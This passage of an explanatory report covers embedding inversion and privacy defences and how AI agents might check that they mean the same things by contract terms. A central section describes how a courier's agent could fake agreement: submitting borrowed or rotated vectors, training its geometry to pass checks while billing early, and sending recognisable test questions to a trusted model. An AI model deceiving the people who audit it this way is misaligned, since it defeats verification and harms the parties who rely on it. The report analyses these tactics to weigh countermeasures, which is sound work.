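| Light noise (σ = 0.01) | About 2% worse | Reconstruct texts with an F1 of 50 to 60, as without noise |
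| Heavy noise (σ = 0.1) | Nearly useless | Reconstruct texts with an F1 of 30 to 38 |
| Noise with a strict formal guarantee (ε = 1) | nDCG@10 of at most 0.011 | Very little |
| Secret transformation | Recall@10 within 0.01 of the original | Undo it with 200 to 400 pairs |
| Translated queries | Recall@300 about 1% lower | Attack the stored documents |
| Encrypted scoring | No measurable change | See which documents the server scores, and attack the stored vectors |
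| Access control | None for permitted documents | Everything, after copying the vectors |

Adding noise to embeddings at first seemed to protect them from inversion. Morris and colleagues added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, which cut Vec2Text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value. ZSinvert later did as well on such embeddings as on clean ones. This is partly because a vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions still has a cosine of about 0.96 with the original after this much noise, so a search guided by closeness still works. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the cosine drops to about 0.34, which ruins both inversion and retrieval. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise before inverting.

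Differential privacy sets a formal limit, ε, on how much a released vector can depend on the text behind it, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. Kurilenko found that ε = 1 made search useless. Search quality matched that of the cluster-based scheme only at ε = 32,768, where an attacker could link at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to their originals. Noise aimed at particular information may reduce quality less. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) concentrates the noise on the dimensions that carry concepts a user wants to hide, and reports less leakage and better performance than two general methods.

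Translation can also serve as a defence. In *Transform Before You Query* (2025), users embed a query with their own encoder, translate the embedding approximately into the server's space, and send the result. Vec2Text's BLEU score for reconstructing text fell from 52 to between 1 and 3. That drop may overstate the protection, since light noise also defeated Vec2Text but not ZSinvert. Recall@300 is also a lenient measure of retrieval, because it counts a relevant document even if it ranks 300th.

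Encryption avoids the trade-off with search quality but takes more time and bandwidth. Kurilenko used CKKS, a form of encryption that allows approximate arithmetic on encrypted numbers, to score documents against an encrypted query. Encryption never changed the top result in 315 trials. To save time and bandwidth, Kurilenko first narrowed the collection to a short list with an unencrypted search. In an earlier version of the system, scoring 40 documents took over half a second, and the encrypted scores took up about 8 megabytes. The system encrypted only the query and the scores, because encrypting the documents too would make a search over a million of them too slow.

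Access control leaves the vectors unchanged, so it doesn't protect them once someone has copied the database. In Nouyep and colleagues' test, removing forbidden documents before ranking raised Recall@10 from 0.28 to 0.44, because those documents no longer took up places in the results.

Industry guidance treats this as an established risk. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, gave vector databases their own entry in its 2025 list for language model applications. The entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, warns that flaws in how systems generate, store or retrieve embeddings can expose sensitive information. An SC Media article published in partnership with OWASP names poor access controls, leaks between customers who share a database, and embedding inversion as risks. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 list moved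 the entry from eighth to ninth place without changing its scope. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves and not storing them in a database run by anyone the owner doesn't fully trust.

### Comparing embeddings without revealing them

Privacy is also a problem when two AI agents check whether they mean the same things by their terms. An agent must share some of its embedding geometry for the comparison, but that geometry also exposes what it embedded.

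Sharing similarities instead of vectors does not solve this. Put an agent's private vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The table of their dot products is K = XᵀX, and a standard decomposition, K = VΛVᵀ, gives

X̂ = Λ^(1/2)Vᵀ

which equals X up to a rotation or reflection (and any unused dimensions). The table of similarities is therefore as revealing as a set of vectors under a secret rotation.

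Relative representations leak in a similar way. If the partner can run the agent's encoder, it can embed the anchors itself. Each similarity to an anchor then gives one linear equation for the private vector, so 768 independent anchors determine the direction of a 768-dimensional vector. Three hundred anchors leave part of the vector unknown, but they may still capture most of the differences between texts if those differences lie in as few directions as Nouyep and colleagues found.

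Comparing only public words and sentences is safer, but each one still gives the partner a known pair, which would help it decode any private vectors it later obtained from the same encoder. If the agent applied a new secret rotation before each exchange, the partner could still compare similarities among the public items but would have no direct pairs for the private ones. With tens of thousands of public items, however, an unpaired method might find the rotation anyway.

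*Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which several parties pool private data. Each party applies its own secret rotation to its data and to a set of shared anchors, with some noise added to the anchors. An analyst uses the noisy anchors to align everyone's data without seeing the originals. But if one participant gives the analyst the true anchors, they can together estimate another party's rotation and reconstruct its data.

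Encrypted scoring could let one agent compute the dot product of its own vector with a partner's private vector without either of them sending a readable vector. But however good the encryption is, an agent that learns the dot products of a 768-dimensional private vector x with 768 linearly independent vectors of its own can solve for x. Agents would therefore have to limit the number of queries or the precision of each result.

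Secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols for calculating a joint result from inputs that stay private, could in principle return a single number such as CKA. This would reveal far less, but it would not show which terms differ. CKA can also stay high when two terms have swapped positions. A yes or no for each term would be more useful, but a dishonest partner could use those answers to test guesses about a private text one at a time.

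## Could an agent shape its embeddings to fake agreement about terms?

Yes, and the simplest way is to send vectors that another model produced, which takes almost no effort. An agent could also train its own model until the geometry of its embeddings looks right, or supply its real embeddings and then act in ways that contradict them. No published experiment appears to have tested an agent that strategically fakes agreement about a term, so the evidence comes from related work on manipulating similarity scores, word vectors and audits.

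### Three ways to fake agreement

Suppose a shop's agent hires a courier's agent and pays for each parcel once it is "delivered". The shop means that the customer has the parcel. The courier would like to bill as soon as a parcel leaves the warehouse. Before signing, the shop's agent sends a few hundred sentences about parcels, asks for their embeddings, and compares the geometry with its own. The courier could cheat in three ways:

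- It runs the sentences through an encoder that the shop trusts and returns those vectors. The model that decides when to bill takes no part in the test.
- It trains its own model until "delivered" lies close to "the customer signed for it", but leaves the billing decisions as they were.
- It returns genuine vectors from a model that represents "delivered" just as the shop's does. The agent still bills at the warehouse door, because the courier has instructed it to.

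Unlike a noisy vector or a failed search, these are deliberate, so repeating the measurement doesn't expose them.

### Embeddings as a report

Embeddings supplied by an interested party are a report about its model, much like a written definition of "delivered". Let T be any test that receives only the reported vectors for items d₁ to dₙ, and let H be a trusted model that passes it:

T(H(d₁), …, H(dₙ)) = accept

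An agent that reports H's vectors gets the same result, whatever model it uses to make decisions. It can also apply a secret rotation to them first, which hides the copying without changing any of these scores.

The argument relies on the agent being able to run a model that passes the test. Open encoders make this easy, and a test that accepts independently trained models can't require a particular encoder. If the shop sends its vectors first, the courier doesn't need a model, since it can rotate those vectors and send them back. The shop could prevent this by withholding its vectors until the courier has sent its own. It could also treat perfect agreement as suspicious, but the courier could avoid this by adding a little noise.

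A badly chosen similarity score makes faking even easier. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA score of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 items in 8,192 dimensions. A corrected version of CKA gave 0.001.

The argument also assumes that the shop sees only the vectors. It therefore doesn't apply to a test that computes the vectors itself, ties them to the model that makes the decisions, or examines those decisions.

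### Changing the geometry but not the behaviour

Training a model to look right is possible because many internal geometries can produce the same output. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so one can stretch or skew the hidden states with Q and let the next layer undo it.

Suppose the courier's model has two hidden coordinates. The first is 1 if the parcel has left the warehouse and −1 if not. The second is 1 if the customer has the parcel and −1 if not. The model bills whenever the first is positive. A parcel still in the warehouse is (−1, −1), one in transit is (1, −1), and one with the customer is (1, 1). The vector for the parcel in transit has a cosine of 0 with each of the other two vectors.

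Suppose we now divide the first coordinate by 3, multiply the second by 3, and adjust the billing layer to compensate. The embedding of a parcel in transit then has a cosine of 0.98 with that of a parcel in the warehouse and −0.98 with that of a parcel the customer has. Judging by these cosines, the model appears to treat a parcel in transit as undelivered, but it still bills for the parcel.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks allow almost any arrangement of hidden states. They arranged the hidden states for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. Requiring the network to tolerate random errors in its parameters reduces this freedom and forces the geometry to reflect the task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry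 in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that similarity tables could be nearly uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different ones. Geometry becomes informative again if the network has the smallest weights that can compute its function. An agent that wants to mislead has no reason to choose such weights, and a partner who sees only its vectors can't check the weights.

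Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, manipulated a trained network directly. They started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and retrained it to minimise

(difference from its original outputs) + λ × (difference from a chosen table of CKA scores)

where λ sets how much the scores matter. The table held the CKA between every two layers. Pushing all the scores up left accuracy at 85.5%, and pushing them all down left it at 85.4%. They could even make the table resemble a picture of a Christmas tree, a goblin or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. These experiments compared layers within one network, so they don't show directly that an agent could match a partner's geometry this closely.

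Their theory explains why CKA is easy to lower. Moving some vectors a long way in one direction can lower it, even if the next layer ignores that direction. Models A and B in the earlier example have a CKA of 1. If Model A's vectors gain a third coordinate that is 10 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" and "car", CKA drops to 0.08, but a later layer that ignores the new coordinate would behave as before.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that data can score high on similarity without containing all the relevant information. They adjusted random numbers step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA could come close to 1 while the numbers still lacked some of the information about the monkeys' task that the recordings contained. CKA gives more weight to directions of high variance,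 so a copy of two-dimensional data can omit one direction and still score 0.99 if the other has nine times its variance. After the best rotation, the overall cosine between copy and original is lower, at 0.95. In one of their datasets, a high score on a Procrustes-based measure implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. A high score on the Procrustes measure is therefore harder to fake, though borrowed vectors score high on both.

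*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity strictly, by how much each representation reveals about the whole input, and proves that such similarity carries over to every task that the input determines. This doesn't contradict the courier example, because the theorem concerns what a later layer could compute. The courier's hidden states contain everything needed to bill correctly, but the billing layer uses something else.

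### Changing a word's meaning through training text

An agent can also move a term's embedding by changing the text its encoder is trained on. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, added short word sequences to the text of Wikipedia and retrained word vectors on the result. Some sequences put a source word next to a target word, while others surrounded the source word with the target's usual neighbours. Across 100 random word pairs, with a limit of about 1,250 added sequences per pair, the source word's median rank among the target's neighbours went from about 192,000 to 2.

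The change also affected translation. Schuster and colleagues invented English words and placed each one next to a real word in the embedding space. They then used MUSE's software and 5,000 known word pairs to fit maps from English to Spanish, Italian and German, without tampering with the maps or the other languages' vectors. When a map translated the real word correctly, it gave the invented word the same translation 72% of the time for Spanish, 58% for Italian and 51% for German.

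Filtering the training text didn't reliably help. A test on tweets removed the half of the sentences that a language model scored as least plausible. When the attackers built their sequences from phrases already in the corpus, the median rank after filtering was still 2.

The attacker in these experiments could alter only a small part of someone else's training text, whereas an agent's developer controls all of the training data. But the experiments used word vectors with one fixed position per word. Encoders of whole texts learn differently, so moving "delivered" in one of them could take a very different number of sentences.

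### What counter-measures leave open

The table applies five counter-measures to the courier's three ways of cheating.

| Counter-measure | Borrowed vectors | Geometry trained to look right | Honest vectors, different conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to a model before test items are drawn | No protection on its own | Prevents tuning to the test items | No protection |
| Proof that the committed model computed the vectors | Works unless the agent commits to the borrowed model | No protection | No protection |
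| Model fingerprint | May show which model is running | Little protection | No protection |
| Third-party encoder | Works | Works, but the agent can tailor its texts | No protection |
| Tests of behaviour | Work if the agent can't recognise them | Work if the agent can't recognise them | Work if the agent can't recognise them |

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a model's weights without revealing them. Its timing matters because a company that knows the audit data in advance can design its training data around them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that in audits of accuracy and fairness, such a company's model could score over 99% on the audit and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography still worked as intended, since the company did use the model it had committed to. Six of nine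 published audit schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Luck and colleagues recommend test data that are independent of the model and its training data, and warn against reusing them. For the shop, this means writing new sentences after the courier has committed. The courier could still train on parcel sentences in general, and its geometry would then look right on the new ones too.

Unlike a commitment alone, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced the vectors, without revealing the weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, cite a system that proves an output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. They stress that such a proof ties the output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by checking a random path through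 the network, from an output back to the input, against the committed weights. It assumes that the commitment is correct. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial language-model services and fixes the weights at publication, before any proof's random challenges are known.

The courier could still commit to the trusted encoder, prove honestly that it computed the vectors, and bill with something else. In the certification process that Luck and colleagues describe, every later answer comes with a proof that the audited model produced it. If each bill needed such a proof, the tested model would also have to do the billing. Borrowed vectors would then help the courier only if the model they came from also made the billing decisions. The proof would not stop a single model from producing convincing geometry while billing early, as in the example with two hidden coordinates. It also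 would not show that the courier had given the model a parcel's true location.

Fingerprints identify a model from its weights, internal states or answers. Developers designed them mainly to detect stolen models. Similarity of embeddings makes a poor fingerprint. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models with no common origin and found corrected CKA scores between 0.61 and 0.80, all above the 0.5 cutoff below which an established method classes models as unrelated. One small Qwen model resembled an unrelated model slightly more than it resembled its own instruction-tuned version. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how internal states change from layer to layer, which requires access to those states.

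Imitating a fingerprint based on weights seems harder. *SELF* (2025) reports that retraining a model to match an unrelated model's fingerprint damaged the retrained model's performance and moved its fingerprint only part of the way toward the target. Fingerprints based on a model's answers depend on keeping the test prompts and expected answers secret. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), attackers who had both could evade detection completely, but nearly all the models remained detectable when attackers knew only the general method.

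A good fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning, because thieves fine-tune the models they steal. A courier could therefore fine-tune a trusted model to bill early, and even a perfect fingerprint would not show the shop that the model had changed.

A third-party encoder prevents the courier from choosing the vectors, but it also removes the courier's model from the test, because the encoder gives "delivered" the same vector no matter who submits the word. To learn anything about the courier, the shop would have to submit texts the courier wrote, such as its definition of "delivered", and the courier can write those to suit the encoder.

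Scientific conferences have this problem with SPECTER, an encoder that helps match submitted papers to reviewers. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) simulated an author and a reviewer who conspire to be matched. The author added up to three sentences and ten keywords to the abstract, and the reviewer chose which past papers to list. Reviewers who had ranked 101st for a paper reached the top five about 92% of the time. When the abstract was unchanged and the reviewer listed only their most similar past paper, they reached the top five 41% of the time. The conference platform has since added safeguards.

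Behavioural tests come closest to measuring what the shop wants to know. The shop could describe a parcel left with a neighbour and ask whether it counts as delivered. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose certifying terms by comparing agents' verdicts on shared cases. But the agent also reports these verdicts itself, so it could send test questions to a trusted model and make its real decisions with another. Schoenegger and colleagues assume honest verdicts, and their experiments include no strategic agent. They acknowledge that an agent could "feign agreement", but think the planning this requires is likely beyond current systems. That is little reassurance, because the agent's owner could do the planning and redirect any request that looks like a test to the trusted model.

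They suggest random audit times and held-out cases as possible safeguards. These work best if test cases look like ordinary business, so the shop could mix parcels whose outcome it already knows into the normal traffic and check the bills. An agent that consulted the trusted model about every parcel and followed its answers would pass, but it would also bill correctly.

### When would faking pay?

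Suppose faking earns the courier an extra g on a contract if nobody notices. With probability p the shop finds out, and the courier then loses the extra gain, pays a fine F and forfeits future business worth V. Faking pays if

(1 − p)g > p(F + V)

Suppose g is €1,000, the honest profit is €500 per contract, and each future contract is worth 5% less to the courier today than the one before it. Future business is worth €9,500. If the shop detects 10% of fakes, the expected gain is €900 and the expected loss of business is €950, so faking doesn't pay even without a fine. If it detects only 5%, the expected gain is €950 and the expected loss is €475, so a fine must exceed €9,500 to deter faking.

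The chance of detection depends on the term. Customers complain about missing parcels, which soon exposes a false "delivered". A term such as "reasonable effort" leaves more room for dispute. Schoenegger and colleagues propose a public record of verdicts and repeated certification, which would make it easier to compare what an agent said about a term with what it later did.

Penalties are harder to impose when faking resembles an honest mistake. Hsieh and colleagues asked researchers to judge manipulated and ordinary abstracts. The manipulated ones drew more complaints about coherence or consistency, but the ordinary ones drew enough that a cheating author could plausibly claim an honest mistake. An agent that manipulated its embeddings could make a similar claim, since honest models also disagree about terms.

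An agent may fake agreement even without planning to cheat. If its model applies "delivered" correctly but arranges its vectors unusually, the agent could fail the test with its own vectors and lose the contract. It could easily avoid this by submitting vectors from a trusted encoder instead, and nobody would be harmed on that contract. But if many agents did this, passing the test would show only that an agent could run a trusted encoder.

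The prospect of repeat business also deters an agent less if it can return under a new name, because it then loses little future business if caught. The shop could ask for a deposit instead. With a 5% chance of detection and no future business at stake, the deposit would have to exceed €19,000 to deter the agent from cheating for a gain of €1,000.

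## Could AI agents use these mappings to verify that their terms correspond?

These mappings can provide only part of the check. Two agents' terms correspond if both agents apply them to the same cases. Comparing embeddings can reveal terms that the agents represent differently, but it can't show whether either agent would apply a term in a doubtful case. Agents that share a language also don't need unpaired translation, because they can embed the same sentences to create as many pairs as they like. No published system appears to carry out the whole check, though researchers have built several of its parts.

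### A possible procedure

Suppose a bookshop's agent hires a distributor's agent to supply printed books and e-books. Their contract uses 50 defined terms, including "delivered". The agents could check the terms in five steps:

1. They write 30 example sentences for each term, embed all 1,500, and send each other the vectors.
2. They fit a Procrustes map to 1,200 of the resulting pairs.
3. They translate the other 300 vectors and count how often the nearest candidate belongs to the same sentence.
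4. For each term, they average the vectors of its sentences, list the closest other terms in each space, and flag the terms whose lists differ most.
5. They discuss the flagged terms, and any others on which payment depends, by describing cases. Each agent records its verdict before it learns the other's.

| Step | What success would establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging vectors | Both agents hold vectors for the same texts | The vectors may come from a model that makes no decisions |
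| Fitting the map | The two spaces have similar shapes for these sentences | The map may fail on other subjects |
| Testing held-out sentences | The map works on new sentences of the same kind | The match may depend on words other than the term |
| Comparing neighbours | The term is related to other terms in similar ways | The agents may draw its boundary differently |
| Discussing cases | The agents give the same verdicts on those cases | They may differ on other cases, or act differently |

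A translated embedding can match the right held-out sentence even if the agents understand the term being tested differently. If the term is "delivered", for example, the words "atlas" and "Monday" may be enough to identify "They delivered the atlas on Monday" among the candidates. A stricter test would use candidate sentences that differ only in the term, such as "They delivered the atlas" and "They dispatched the atlas".

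Agents can compare neighbours without the map, since each can compute similarities within its own space. They need the map only for texts that one agent has embedded and the other hasn't. Some disagreement about neighbours is normal, even between spaces whose words can be matched almost perfectly, as in Moschella and colleagues' test with English word vectors. Flagging the terms with the lowest overlap therefore makes more sense than requiring a fixed level of overlap.

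The vectors can reveal the text they encode, so the agents should use public sentences. They should also treat a good result as provisional, because the vectors are easy to fake.

### Three levels of agreement

Agents can agree about a term's neighbours, its ordinary cases or its borderline cases, and agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. Suppose the bookshop's and the distributor's agents have identical embeddings but different cutoffs, like the two agents that disagreed about "dog-like". The bookshop's agent calls an order "delivered" if its cosine similarity with the term is at least 0.8, while the distributor's agent requires only 0.6, so they disagree about an order that scores 0.7.

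| Case | Cosine with "delivered" | Bookshop's agent | Distributor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book handed to the customer | 0.95 | Delivered | Delivered |
| Book still in the van | 0.40 | Not delivered | Not delivered |
| Book left at the door | 0.75 | Not delivered | Delivered |
| E-book available for download, not yet opened | 0.65 | Not delivered | Delivered |

"Delivered" has the same neighbours in both agents' embedding spaces, and any geometric test would give a perfect score. The agents also agree about a book that has been handed over and one still in the van. But they disagree about books left at the door and unopened e-books. If those account for 60 and 90 of the month's 1,000 orders, the agents will dispute 150 invoices.

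*Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents in a network can interpret a message the same way and still act on it differently, so a shared representation is not enough to coordinate them.

The embeddings could still help the agents choose which cases to ask about. If each agent's verdicts depended only on how close a case is to "delivered", they could sort 1,000 cases by cosine similarity to that word and find each agent's cutoff with about ten questions, halving the remaining range each time. Real verdicts may depend on something else, such as whether anyone signed for the parcel, and then no single cutoff would separate the cases.

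### How errors accumulate over a glossary

If each of the 50 terms has a 0.98 chance of being matched correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To be 95% sure that the whole glossary is correct, the agents would need about 99.9% accuracy per term. An audit would have to check about 3,000 test items without finding an error to support that figure.

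The errors are probably not independent, however. If the agents match their terms one to one, one wrong match forces at least one more. For example, if one agent's "delivered" is paired with the other's "dispatched", the first agent's "dispatched" must also be matched wrongly. An accuracy of 98% means an average of one wrong term per 50-term glossary. Since errors come at least two at a time, at most half of all glossaries can contain any, so the chance that all 50 terms are right is at least 0.5.

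Errors can cluster much more than that. Related terms can go wrong together because their vectors come from the same kinds of text, and a bad rotation misplaces nearly every term. If 98% of runs got every term right and 2% got every term wrong, the accuracy per term and the chance of a perfect glossary would both be 98%. If the agents look up each term separately instead of matching one to one, the errors could also be spread so evenly that every glossary contained exactly one error. The same accuracy per term is then compatible with any chance of a perfect glossary from 0 to 98%. Finding the true figure would require checking whole glossaries for many pairs of agents.

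### When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

The procedure assumes that one agent's concepts have counterparts in the other's model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when this is guaranteed. They consider latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas inferred from the motion of its molecules.

Let Alice and Bob be two agents that observe X₁ and X₂, and let Λᴬ and Λᴮ be the latent variables that they use to explain them. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's under three conditions:

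- **Same predictions.** Both agents give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two observations, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out her variable from either observation alone, so that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The argument is that X₁ and X₂ each contain the full value of Λᴬ, so Λᴬ is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common passes through Λᴮ, so Λᴮ must determine Λᴬ.

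Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable he uses. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since either one satisfies mediation. To cover both cases, Alice must be able to compute her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately satisfies the conditions. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of it, and two distant chunks have little else in common. The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting which side came up more often in each batch. The answer is nearly always the same for both. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

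A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires that the two observations share some value that each fully reveals, and that they be independent given that value. Suppose the observations are the driver's record and the customer's next message, and the variable is whether the parcel reached the address. If the customer says nothing, the parcel may have arrived, or the customer may not have missed it yet. Redundancy fails because the message alone doesn't show which is true. Translation between two particular agents may still be possible in such a case, but it is no longer guaranteed.

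The theorem also concerns variables, not words. Both agents could represent "left at the door" perfectly and still disagree about whether it counts as "delivered". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem does not imply that the function from one variable to the other is a rotation, or that comparing embeddings would find that function.

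### Semantic channel equalization

Communications engineers have worked on a closely related problem in semantic communication, where a transmitter sends a neural network's representation of data, such as an image, and a second network at the receiver uses it to perform a task. If different companies trained the two networks, the receiver can't interpret the representation. *Semantic Channel Equalizer* (2023) proposed correcting the mismatch with a set of ready-made transformations between the networks' embedding spaces, applied before or after transmission.

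Most later methods fit a map to pairs, which engineers call semantic pilots. In *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025) used two image networks that differed only in their random seed. The receiver couldn't reconstruct meaningful images without a map, but with 10,000 pairs and a clear signal, all five maps they tested came close to the quality of a matched transmitter and receiver.

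*Over-the-Air Semantic Alignment via Dual Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (Pandolfo, Stylianopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes doing the translation in hardware, with stacked panels that alter the radio waves as they pass. One of its methods is "zero-shot", meaning that the two sides don't exchange any vectors in advance, but it still relies on pairs because both sides must embed the same reference samples in the same order.

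In the version with real numbers, each side puts its vectors for the reference samples in the rows of a matrix X and computes

F = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

so that FᵀF = I. The transmitter sends F₁x in place of its vector x, and the receiver multiplies the result by F₂ᵀ. If the receiver's space is the transmitter's rotated by Q, then F₂ = F₁Qᵀ, and

F₂ᵀF₁x = QF₁ᵀF₁x = Qx

The receiver gets the correctly rotated vector without either side disclosing its vectors for the reference samples. This would suit agents that don't want to exchange a full list of embeddings.

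These studies measure success at a task, but a receiver can succeed even when the translation is inexact. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, sent representations of images in 200 categories to a receiver that classified them. They measured both the receiver's accuracy and the distance between each translated vector and the one the receiver's own encoder would have produced. Smaller distances generally went with higher accuracy, but in many cases a less exact translation gave better results. Some receivers did better with another, stronger encoder than with their own.

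### Language models that exchange internal states

Since 2025, several groups have let language-model agents pass each other internal states instead of text, because text discards much of what the sender has computed. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can share their caches of intermediate results directly, while different models generally need some alignment.

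*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Procrustes map to rotate the sender's final hidden states for the last 64 tokens of its message towards the model's input embeddings of those tokens. The message therefore supplies the pairs used to fit the map. StateBridge had the best or equal best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 82.4%, compared with 78.9% for agents that exchanged text. But all the agents in each run used the same model, so the results don't show that the method could connect independently trained models.

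Results between different models are mixed. *J-Comm* (2026) sent messages from a Qwen model to a smaller Llama model, pairing tokens that have the same spelling in both models. The Llama model answered an average of 75 out of 198 science questions correctly with these messages, 73 with text, and 40 on its own. The messages clearly helped but were not clearly better than text.

In *LatComm* (2026), a small Gemma model averaged 59.0% across 12 datasets when it received trained messages from a Qwen model. It averaged 54.0% when the message was the same for every input, and scored about 28% without training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the Qwen model had read.

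Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, found that none of their attempts to share states between models from different families did better than giving the receiving model no help. They also found that a model may not work with states that are geometrically similar to its own. In one test, they replaced a model's attention keys, which it uses to decide which earlier words to consult, with the most similar keys it had produced for other texts. The replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the originals, but the model answered none of 200 questions correctly. It got 66.5% right with its own keys and 18% right when the answer was missing from its text.

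A gain in accuracy may also depend little on the message's content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing each message with one about a different problem. With Qwen3-4B, passing internal states raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 15.0 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still gave 8.3 of those points, so the content accounted for only 6.7. With Qwen3-8B, the wrong messages gave 8.1 of the 10.0 points gained. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the shares are uncertain, but other studies would benefit from the same control.

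*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing meaning. Changing the fact given to the sender changed the receiver's answer 89.4% of the time, and the receiver chose the new fact 72.9% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' hidden-state swaps similarly tested whether a particular fact got through, using a map fitted to facts that both models could recall. But one model can pass a fact to another without the two agreeing on exactly what a term covers. None of these studies tested whether the sender and receiver would give the same verdict on a borderline case, such as a book left at the door.

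### Ontology matching

Ontology matching deals more directly with terms. An ontology is a formal list of concepts with their definitions and relations, such as a hospital's catalogue of diseases. Embedding-based methods turn each concept's name and description into a vector and propose the closest concepts in two ontologies as matches. If the same encoder embeds both ontologies, the methods don't need to translate between spaces. Benchmarks compare the proposals with matches approved by experts, which partly tests whether the matched concepts mean the same thing. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that two hospitals would classify an unusual patient in the same way.

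Ashoff and Rodu developed a statistical test for comparing an embedding space with an ontology or another embedding space. It repeatedly draws samples from both, summarises how the points in each sample cluster, and checks whether the summaries differ by more than chance. When they retrained a Llama model to treat different words as having the same definition, the test detected the damage. Two agents could use it as a quick check on their glossaries as a whole, but it would miss a swap between "delivered" and "dispatched".

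### Is it better just to ask?

The best argument for using geometry is that it takes little computation. To compare ten cases for each of 10,000 terms, each agent would have to give 100,000 verdicts, whereas embedding the terms takes a single pass. Using geometry might also turn up a problem with a term that nobody had thought to ask about.

Suppose two agents use 20 out of 1,000 terms differently, and the comparison flags 16 of those along with 10% of the other 980. The agents would have 114 terms to discuss instead of 1,000, but would miss four real differences. These rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured how many misunderstandings the comparison would catch. It would probably work best for large differences, such as a term used in two completely different senses, and worst for the borderline cases that lead to disputes.

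Direct questions test the agents' verdicts themselves. The certification that Schoenegger and colleagues propose needs no embeddings and works between any two agents that can read the same description. People can also follow the exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that third parties lose this ability when agents communicate through internal states, a loss that would matter to an arbitrator settling a dispute about 150 invoices.

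Asking agents questions also has weaknesses. An agent may answer one way in a test and act differently in practice, and two agents may interpret the description of a case differently. For example, one might take "left at the door" to include the lobby of a block of flats, while the other might not. Photographs and past invoices can settle some of these doubts, but no list of cases covers everything that might happen.

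Agents often won't be able to use these mappings, because many commercial language models return only text and don't expose their internal vectors. According to Deng and colleagues, deployed systems of multiple language-model agents all communicate in text. A company may also sell access to an embedding model, but it is usually separate from the model that makes the agent's decisions, so comparing its vectors would reveal little about how the agent applies a term.

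Two agents running on the same model would produce identical embeddings of the glossary, even if their owners had told them different things about paying for unopened e-books. Comparing the vectors would therefore not reveal the difference, although asking a single question would.
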